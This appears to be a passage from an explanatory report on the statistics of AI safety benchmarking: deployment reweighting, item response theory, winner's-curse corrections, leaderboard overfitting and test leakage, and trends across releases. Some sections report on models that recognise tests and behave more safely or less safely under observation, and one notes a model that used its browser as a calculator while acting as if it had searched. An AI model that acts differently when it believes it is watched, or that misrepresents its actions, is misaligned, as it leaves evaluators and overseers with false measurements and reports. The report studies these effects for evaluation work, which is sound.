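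The chosen mix could match real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weights failure rates by how common each category of harm is in deployment because, if the harms are equally serious, a 1% failure rate matters more in a common category than in a rare one.

A developer with access to real conversations can sample from them directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had a new OpenAI model write the next response. They then checked their forecasts of misbehaviour against real use after release. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 84% of cases. For types involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right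 in 92% of cases, compared with 54%, close to chance, for OpenAI's tests with prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of the rates themselves were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. One type of misbehaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, not to the mix of conversations.

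Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the same study, a detector model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, reweighting can't correct for the change.

Outside evaluators don't have the private data, but Williams and colleagues used an older public set of conversations to predict which of two OpenAI models would do better, and they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but not accurate enough to decide between two models.

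### Anchors that link two tests

Researchers can also link two tests with *anchors*, which are prompts that appear in both or models that take both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that shared test-takers work particularly well for AI because a model can take any number of tests, which pupils rarely can.

Suppose a reference model fails on 10% of one test and 20% of another. Its odds of failure are 1 to 9 on the first and 1 to 4 on the second, so the second test multiplies the odds by 2.25. Model V fails on 5% of the first test and model W on 8% of the second. W's odds of failure are 0.087. Dividing them by 2.25 gives 0.039, or an expected failure rate of about 3.7% on the first test, which is lower than V's 5%.

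The adjustment depends on four measured rates, each with its own error. With 1,000 prompts per test and independent errors, the adjusted gap between V and W is about 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to establish which model is safer.

*Item response theory* does this prompt by prompt. A common version gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones:

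P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model with θ = b has a 50% chance of responding safely. Once an evaluator has estimated a and b for every prompt on a common scale, they can also place models that answered different prompts on that scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to link 38 capability benchmarks through 179 models. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

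The same assumption is harder to defend for safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in ability between the language models. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Language models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked harmful. Putting both kinds of test on one "safety" scale would therefore make little sense. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also note that safety benchmarks target different harms, not one shared competence.

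Within a single benchmark, the method can spread out models that all score well. On one set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and Spagliardi and colleagues' ability estimates for them ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But at the top of the scale, one failure more or fewer could change a model's estimate a lot, because a score of 99.9% on 1,000 prompts means one failure.

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the formula above also assumes a model with a higher θ is more likely to succeed on every prompt. It can't represent a case where V is safer in English and W is safer in Korean.

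Evaluators can check the anchors for *differential item functioning*, in which a prompt is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses anchors to look for this in translated questions. An anchor prompt that one developer has trained on would have the same problem and make that developer's model look safer across the whole scale.

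### How much worse deployment can be

Sometimes an evaluator knows only roughly how deployment differs from the test. A worst-case bound is still possible. For each kind of input, let q be its share of the test, p its share of deployment, and r the model's failure rate on it. If no kind is more than M times as common in deployment as in the test, then p ≤ M × q for every kind, and

deployment rate = sum of p × r ≤ M × (sum of q × r) = M × test rate

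If M is 20, an upper bound of 0.1% on the test failure rate becomes an upper bound of 2% in deployment. The deployment rate can reach that bound. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1% of the test, and the model fails on 10% of those inputs and on no others. Its test failure rate is then 0.1%. If that kind makes up 20% of deployment, the failure rate there is 2%.

Multiplying by M can change which of two models has the lower upper bound on risk. In the first section, the upper bound was 0.99% for model A and 0.26% for model B. If M is 2 for A's test and 20 for B's, the upper bounds for deployment are about 2% for A and 5.2% for B.

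No value of M is large enough to cover kinds of input that are missing from the test, because their q is zero. If these inputs make up 3% of deployment, they could raise the failure rate by up to 3 percentage points, just as missing verdicts can.

The calculation also assumes that r is the same in the test and in deployment, and someone has to justify the value of M. Usage records might support a value for ordinary users, but they won't support one for attackers, who can find one prompt that works and send it thousands of times.

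### Fixed prompts and the population behind them

Two evaluators with the same results can also report different intervals because they are estimating different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to failure rates.

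Suppose two models answer 200 prompts, and each always responds the same way to the same prompt. One fails on 10 prompts and the other on 18, including six that both fail. The first model is certainly safer on these 200 prompts, because a comparison limited to them has no sampling error. The evidence about the wider population of similar prompts comes from the 16 prompts that only one model fails. The first model fails 4 of these and the second fails 12. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.08, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

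NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that real pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy (accuracy on a fixed set of questions) but not in generalized accuracy (accuracy across the population of questions that the set represents). The usual standard error treats the questions as a random sample, so it is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

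Keller and colleagues also tested statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question. These models require more assumptions, but they gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy on data from 22 language models.

A customer usually cares about the whole population of prompts, since users will send prompts other than the 200 in the test. But the wider interval is valid only if the test prompts resemble a random sample from that population. Prompts that a small team wrote to cover its own list of concerns probably don't resemble one.

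The choice of population can also change how certain a ranking looks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. The models were clearly distinguishable when every answer was treated as a separate observation. But when the researchers treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, many rank intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth.

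The average gap between any two models was the same in both analyses, but the standard error changed because the gap varied a lot between subjects. Treating the wordings as the sample again gave a clear order, even with only 57 wordings, so the choice of subject mattered more than the choice of wording. These were knowledge tests, but a safety ranking that averages over cybercrime, self-harm and fraud could have the same problem.

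### Ranks on tasks nobody has tested

A rank interval on one test doesn't show where a model will rank on the next. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a *prediction interval* for this, meaning a range that should contain the model's rank on a new task. For N tasks and an error level α, the steps for one model are:

1. Calculate the model's rank interval on each task.
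2. Sort the N best possible ranks from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (N + 1) × α/2, rounded down.
3. Sort the N worst possible ranks in the same way, and take the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − α/2), rounded up.

The two results are the ends of the prediction interval. If the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, the interval contains the model's rank on a new task with probability at least 1 − α minus the error level of the separate rank intervals.

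For MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini used 47 subjects to predict ranks on the other ten. They set α to 50% and the error level of the separate intervals to 5%, so the guaranteed coverage was only 45%. The intervals reached that level for every model, but a customer would probably want a higher guarantee.

A stronger guarantee requires many tasks, because α must be at least 2/(N + 1) for N tasks. A 90% guarantee, with a 5% error level for the separate intervals, requires at least 39 tasks. With eight benchmarks, as in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the best possible guarantee is about 73%. In both cases, the prediction interval runs from the best rank the model could hold on any task to the worst.

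Adding prompts steadily narrows an ordinary confidence interval, but adding tasks doesn't steadily narrow a prediction interval. If a model ranks second on some tasks and ninth on others, a valid prediction interval for its rank has to be wide. The interval can also be wide because each test was too short. Neuhof and Benjamini found two models with identical prediction intervals on a set of data-analysis tasks. One had uncertain ranks on most tasks, while the other had precise ranks on some and uncertain ranks on others. Longer tests would do more to narrow the first model's interval.

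The guarantee also requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the old ones. It would not hold if prediction intervals from tests of chatbot refusals were used to predict a model's rank on its first test as an agent with access to a company's email.

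## Overfitting to a safety leaderboard

A 95% interval has its stated coverage only if nobody used the test to choose or train the model. If developers did, the interval for a failure rate tends to be too low. Adding prompts from the same source may then only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Overfitting to a safety leaderboard can happen in four ways. A developer can test many variants of a model and release the one with the best score. It can submit successive versions to a leaderboard and keep the changes that help. It can train on the test items, on purpose or because they leaked into its training data. Finally, the model itself can recognise a test and behave more safely than usual. The effect of choosing among variants is easy to calculate, but the effect of test recognition is hard to measure.

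### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, all with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each on 1,000 separate prompts. The standard error is 0.69 percentage points, so some variants will score below 5% by luck. If the developer releases the variant with the lowest observed rate, that rate will be about 3.9% on average. This is the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the best of several noisy scores to overstate true quality.

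For N equally safe variants with independent, normally distributed errors, the luckiest score is better than the truth by an average of

E(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

standard errors. Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that one variant's luck is below x. The term φ(x) stands for one variant having luck x, Φ(x)^(N − 1) for all the others having less, and N for the fact that any variant could be the lucky one.

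If any of the N variants has a 95% interval that falls entirely below the true rate by chance, the best variant's interval does too, so its coverage is about 0.975^N for larger N. The coverage of a one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.95^N.

| Variants tested | Average overstatement, in standard errors | Coverage of the best variant's 95% interval | Coverage of its one-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
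| 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88% | 77% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% | 60% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8% | 0.6% |

Records with no failures are just as vulnerable. If a developer tests ten variants that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one will complete 300 trials without failing, which would put its upper bound just below its true failure rate. With 27 variants, the chance is 74%.

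These figures assume that each variant is tested on separate prompts. If all variants answer the same prompts, an easy set helps them all equally and doesn't affect which one is chosen. When the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so for ten variants and a correlation of 0.75 it is 0.77 standard errors instead of 1.54.

Variants usually differ in their true failure rates too, so choosing by score also finds a safer model. If the true rates vary by as much as the scores' standard error, the best of ten scores about 2.2 standard errors better than the average variant, and half of that difference comes from a lower true failure rate. Releasing the variant with the best score is therefore sensible, but the developer shouldn't report that score as its failure rate.

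A buyer who picks the top model from a table has the same problem, even if every developer ran one honest test. With 20 equally safe models, the top score overstates its model's safety by an average of 1.87 standard errors. If each developer had released the best of ten variants, the top model would be the best of 200, and the overstatement would be about 2.7 standard errors, but the buyer couldn't tell this from the table.

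### Corrected intervals for a winner

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey published a correction for the winner's curse in 2024. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes its two versions, conditional and hybrid.

The conditional version takes into account that the winner's score had to beat the runner-up's. Write w for the winner's observed failure rate, r for the runner-up's, s for the winner's standard error and θ for its true failure rate. If the scores are independent, the chance of a result as low as w, given that it had to be below r, is

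Φ((w − θ)/s) / Φ((r − θ)/s)

The 95% interval runs from the value of θ for which this chance is 97.5% up to the value for which it is 2.5%. The value for which it is 50% is a corrected estimate, equally likely to be too high or too low.

The correction depends on the gap between the winner and the runner-up. All figures in this table are in standard errors, and the last two columns are distances above the winner's observed rate:

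| Gap to the runner-up | Corrected estimate | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 3.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 37 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction to the ordinary interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors above the observed rate. For a narrow winner, the conditional interval is too long to be useful, and it grows without limit as the winner's lead over the second-best model approaches zero. Narrow wins are common among similar models. With ten equally safe models, the average gap between the best and second-best scores is 0.54 standard errors.

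The hybrid version limits the interval's length. It starts with simultaneous intervals for all the models at a strict level such as 99.5%, which for ten models extend 3.48 standard errors on either side of each estimate. It then calculates the conditional interval, assuming that the winner's true rate lies inside its simultaneous interval and using the rest of the 5% error allowance. The result can't be longer than the simultaneous interval.

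*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid interval has the right coverage on average over repeated tests, but not necessarily among the tests that a particular model wins. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the interval also can't shrink all the way to the ordinary interval when one model is far ahead, because the method has already used part of its error allowance.

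For ten models, a buyer could instead extend the ordinary interval to 2.80 standard errors on either side, which covers all ten true rates at once, including the winner's. But all of these methods require the number of candidates, or at least the runner-up's score, and a developer that publishes only the released variant's result gives the buyer neither. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen model again on fresh prompts and report only the second result, for which an ordinary interval is valid.

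### Feedback from repeated submissions

When a developer adjusts a model after each score, later variants depend on earlier results, so the formulas for N fixed variants no longer apply. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how quickly this can corrupt a leaderboard. In its example, participants in a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, predict hidden yes/no labels.

An attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score better than 50% and combines them by majority vote on each label. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, so the combined list agrees with them much more often. After k submissions on n labels, the combined list's measured error is below 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), but on new items it is still no better than guessing.

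A leaderboard for safety filters, which label prompts as harmful or harmless, would be open to the same attack. Chatbot developers can't exploit the scores as directly, but if they keep every change that lowers the measured failure rate, they will also keep some that lowered it only by chance.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the *Ladder*, gives participants less information. For a safety test, it would work as follows:

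1. Choose a step size η, such as 1 percentage point.
2. When a developer submits a model, calculate its failure rate on the hidden test.
3. If this rate is lower than the developer's published best by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

If the published best is 5% and a new model has a measured rate of 4.6%, the published best stays at 5%, and the developer learns only that the model was not a clear improvement. A measured rate of 3.7% would change the published best to 4%.

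The Ladder guarantees, with high probability, that the published score is close to the lowest true failure rate among all models submitted so far, whatever strategy the developer uses. The proof works because the published score can change only rarely. Failure rates lie between 0 and 1, so the score can improve by η or more only about 1/η times. This limits the number of feedback histories a developer could see, and so the number of models it could build in response. An ordinary error bound can then cover all of those models at once.

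For k submissions and n prompts, the maximum error is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it rises very slowly with the number of submissions. No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log(k)/n). But even with the best step size, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a maximum error of about 15 percentage points at 95% confidence for 100 submissions and 10,000 prompts, so it can't be used to certify a failure rate of 1%.

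The Ladder did much better than this in practice. Blum and Hardt attacked a version that automatically sets the step size to one standard error of the paired difference between the new model and the previous best. With 4,000 hidden labels, the bias was no larger than expected from picking the luckiest of the random submissions, while the ordinary leaderboard's bias grew rapidly. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, so the protection had little downside, though the contest had seen little overfitting anyway.

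A developer can weaken the protection by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer with 27 accounts would therefore require a test about 27 times as long.

### Private testing on Arena

There is good evidence that developers test many variants in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied Arena, the website where people vote for the better of two answers. It analyzed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. It also sampled matchups on the site from January to March 2025 to find unreleased models. Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. Arena did not require developers to publish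 the scores of variants they didn't release.

Singh and colleagues then tried the strategy themselves. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the intervals of the two identical models overlap, so the scores are not evidence of a difference. This is correct, since each interval extends about 21 points on either side and the 17-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors of the difference. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can test two identical models and publish only the higher score gains from luck alone. With a standard error of about 11 points per score, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points on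 average.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage in general. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, the best of 50 equal models gains 2.25 standard errors, so this estimate is plausible if the standard error is about 5 points. LMArena's objection seems right, especially since any gain from real differences between variants isn't an overstatement.

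LMArena also says that the bias disappears as new votes come in after release. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would leave 60% of the overstatement. A safety benchmark with a fixed set of prompts collects no fresh data, so the whole overstatement would remain.

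Singh and colleagues also complain about unequal access to data. They estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test whether such data helps, they trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users, the versions beat a reference model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. The gains did not carry over to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

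LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the results don't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. That is fair, but most safety benchmarks are also fixed tests with AI judges. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs Arena and many of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

### Whether rankings survive a new test

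Heavy reuse of a test set doesn't always ruin a ranking. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. If the progress on the old test had come from overfitting, the newer models should have lost most of their lead on the new one. Recht and colleagues thought accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

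Blum and Hardt had suggested that reuse might do so little harm because researchers may, in effect, follow the Ladder themselves by acting only on clear improvements over the previous best.

Safety tests may not hold up as well. A developer needs the correct label for each image to cheat on ImageNet, but needs only the requests to cheat on a test of harmful requests, because a refusal is the right answer to almost all of them. A developer can train a model to refuse every prompt on a public list without making it any better at refusing new ones.

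If a model has learned to refuse particular prompts, its refusals of them are not evidence about how it handles other prompts. If a developer had trained on 90% of AdvBench's 520 prompts, only 52 would be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate of a model that passes them all would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%.

Leaks are common in capability tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models (the raw models that developers train further into chatbots) could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers. It also cites score drops of 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points after slight changes to familiar tasks. In a music task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro could list the four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked, although the instructions didn't mention them.

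The evidence on safety tests is mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8% accuracy, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Sampling error can't explain a difference this large, and such uneven drops can easily change a ranking.

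Still, this test doesn't isolate overfitting. Many of Young's new prompts disguised harmful requests as research or business tasks, and such requests may be harder to spot. A filter trained on other kinds of attack could fail on them even if its training data included none of the public prompts.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found a much smaller effect. It tested 14 models on an older safety benchmark and on modernised prompts, using the same judge for both. The average safety score fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two models improved slightly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both versions. On the new prompts, they did so only because their developers' moderation systems blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so those scores don't measure how the models themselves would respond.

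A better check for overfitting uses old and new prompts of the same difficulty. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has a practice set for developers, a confidential official set, and reserve prompts to swap in later. The practice and official sets have the same design and contain 12,000 prompts each. If a model fails on about 5% of prompts, a gap of more than about 0.55 percentage points between the two sets would be significant at the 5% level. Publishing both scores for each model would show whether its developer had overfitted to the practice set.

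But keeping prompts secret is difficult. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that private testing depends on a trusted third party and that developers of closed models often can't share their weights with one. The evaluator then has to send the prompts to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues make the same point about Arena, where developers who host their own models can collect every prompt those models receive. The prompts in a private test may therefore be new to the developer only the first time the test is run, unless the developer agrees not to keep them.

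### Models that recognise a test

Even fresh, secret prompts don't help if the model can detect that they are a test. In an extreme case, a model might be as good at this as the detector that Williams and colleagues used, recognising 98.9% of tests and mistaking 5% of real conversations for tests. If it never fails in conversations it classifies as tests and fails in 2% of the others, its failure rate will be 0.022% in testing and 1.9% in deployment. A longer test would give a very precise interval around 0.022%.

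Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 746 transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

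These figures are for models that were explicitly asked whether they were being tested, so they don't show how often a model considers this unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. What a model writes is also an unreliable guide to whether it has noticed a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the internal activity of six open models could be used to partly separate test prompts from real ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign that it had noticed the test. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being in a test.

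Experiments that change a model's internal activity provide more direct evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which suppressing one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed test awareness and less common when they added it.

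The effect can also go the other way. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks nothing real is at stake. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers were about to review its answer made it about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same message made Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. If the two models refused equally often in real use, a test with this message would show a gap of about 56 points.

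Many models may hardly react to being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a *compliance gap*, the difference in how often a model complies depending on whether it thinks it is under observation, of more than 1%. For comparing models, though, an effect on only some of them is worse than an equal effect on all, which would at least tend to preserve their order.

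Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish test-recognition scores next to safety results. The scores would help buyers see which results to distrust, but evaluators can't yet use them to correct an interval. The scores also depend on the method, since Li and colleagues found that changing which models' real conversations they included could change how the tested models ranked.

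## Telling whether models are getting safer over time

A new model is safer than its predecessor if it fails less often on the same distribution of inputs, under the same conditions and by the same definition of failure. Published figures often don't show whether it does, because developers change their tests along with their models.

A developer's upper bound on the failure rate can fall from 1% for one release to 0.1% for the next even if the model hasn't changed. The same model could get the first bound by passing 300 trials and the second by passing 3,000. If its true failure rate were 0.01%, it would pass all 300 trials 97% of the time and all 3,000 trials 74% of the time.

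Other changes can have a similar effect. The new test items may be easier, or the red team may have learned better attacks. If the old judge caught 90% of failures and its replacement catches 70%, the measured failure rate will fall from 1.8% to 1.4% even if the true rate stays at 2%. The developer may also put a new filter around an unchanged model. This makes the system safer for customers whose requests pass through the filter, but not for anyone who runs the model without it.

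### Rerunning old models

The most direct solution is to run the old model on the new test. The research nonprofit METR (2026) did this for its *time horizons*, which measure capability rather than safety. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original set, and 61 times as long on the enlarged set. If METR had tested only GPT-5 on the enlarged set and kept the old figure for GPT-4, the ratio would have been 40, which is wrong for both sets.

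METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. The 95% intervals overlap heavily (4.2 to 18.1 and 2.8 to 12.4 minutes), but a paired test on the task scores found a significant difference for two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3. The intervals are wide mostly because a different set of tasks could have given a different horizon, and that uncertainty cancels out when both runs use the same tasks.

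METR couldn't rerun some older models because they were no longer publicly available. A developer who wants to demonstrate progress should therefore keep old models available for testing. It should also save their responses, so that a new judge can grade the old and new responses together.

Another option is a sealed anchor set, a group of secret prompts that every release answers under the same settings. Once models pass every prompt, the set can't show further improvement. With 1,000 prompts and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate stays at 0.3% even if later models are safer. The evaluator can replace a quarter of the prompts at each release, so that consecutive tests share three quarters of their prompts. But comparing the first release with the last then requires a chain of adjustments, each with its own error.

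### Crossing old and new attacks

Attackers improve too, so retesting the old model with the old attacks isn't enough. Suppose a red team succeeded on 40 of 500 harmful requests against last year's model. This year it uses newer methods against a new model and succeeds on 50 of 500. The attack success rate rose from 8% to 10%, so the new model looks slightly worse.

To separate the two changes, the evaluator tests all four combinations, with 500 separate requests for each:

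| | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 20% |
| New model | 2% | 10% |

The new model is safer against both sets of attacks. The attack success rate is 6 percentage points lower with the old attacks (95% interval 3.3 to 8.7) and 10 points lower with the new ones (5.6 to 14.4). The original comparison of 8% with 10% combined the effects of a safer model and stronger attacks, but it is still the right one for finding out whether attackers succeed more often than they did last year.

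The new model cut the success rate by a factor of four for the old attacks but only by a factor of two for the new ones. This difference may be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two factors runs from 0.9 to 4.2, which includes 1. If the difference is real, perhaps the developer trained the model specifically against the old attacks. Showing that a model improved more against one set of attacks than another takes more data than showing that it improved at all.

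If the red team refined the new attacks on the new model, they target its particular weaknesses, and the old model will look too safe. Repeating the whole search on each model with the same budget is fairer than reusing saved prompts.

### Fitting a trend

With more than two releases, an evaluator can fit a line through all the results. Write yᵢ for the observed failure rate of release i and tᵢ for its date or number. A simple model is

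yᵢ = a + b × tᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where b is the trend, eᵢ is sampling error with standard error sᵢ, and uᵢ is the amount by which the release's true rate lies off the line, with standard deviation τ. Each release gets the weight wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), so a short test counts for less. With t̄ and ȳ as the weighted averages, the estimated trend and its standard error are

b = Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)²

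SE = 1 / √(Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Suppose five releases each answer 1,000 separate prompts and fail on 60, 48, 52, 40 and 41. No release differs significantly from the one before it, and even the first and last are only 1.94 standard errors apart. But if every release has a standard error of about 0.68 percentage points and τ is zero, the fitted line falls by 0.46 points per release with a standard error of 0.21, which is a significant trend (z = 2.15).

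This result depends on τ, the standard deviation of the true rates around the line. If τ is 0.5 points, the standard error of the trend rises to 0.27 and z falls to 1.7. Five releases are too few to estimate τ well, so the evaluator should report the trend for several values of τ.

For rare failures, it is better to model the log odds of failure using the raw counts. A straight line fitted to low failure rates soon predicts negative rates, and a test with no failures has an estimated standard error of zero, which would give it infinite weight if τ were zero. Fitting a line to upper bounds is a mistake, because the line will fall whenever the tests get longer, even if the models are no safer.

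### The METR series

METR's time horizons are one of the few long series in which each model has a published interval. On the January tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729, so the upper end is more than four times the lower. The estimate of the trend is much more precise. For models since 2023, METR estimated that the horizon doubled every 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. The estimate from the old tasks was 165 days.

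A trend can be more certain than its points because the points share some errors. If METR's human experts were all 50% too slow, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would be right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error of this kind could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

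Individual estimates become less reliable as models approach the limit of what the test can measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

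In a March note, METR (2026) also showed how much the choice of curve can matter. When its researcher counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's record. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. A safety index based on a fitted curve could move in the wrong direction for the same reason.

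Most reasonable alternatives in that note gave estimates inside METR's intervals. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) allows a curved relation between human time and difficulty, and some of its estimates fall outside those intervals. It finds that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases that look the same on METR's plot.

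The trend is also hard to extrapolate. METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data aren't enough to choose between competing growth curves. The series is good evidence that horizons have grown quickly, but a forecast several years ahead depends heavily on the choice of curve.

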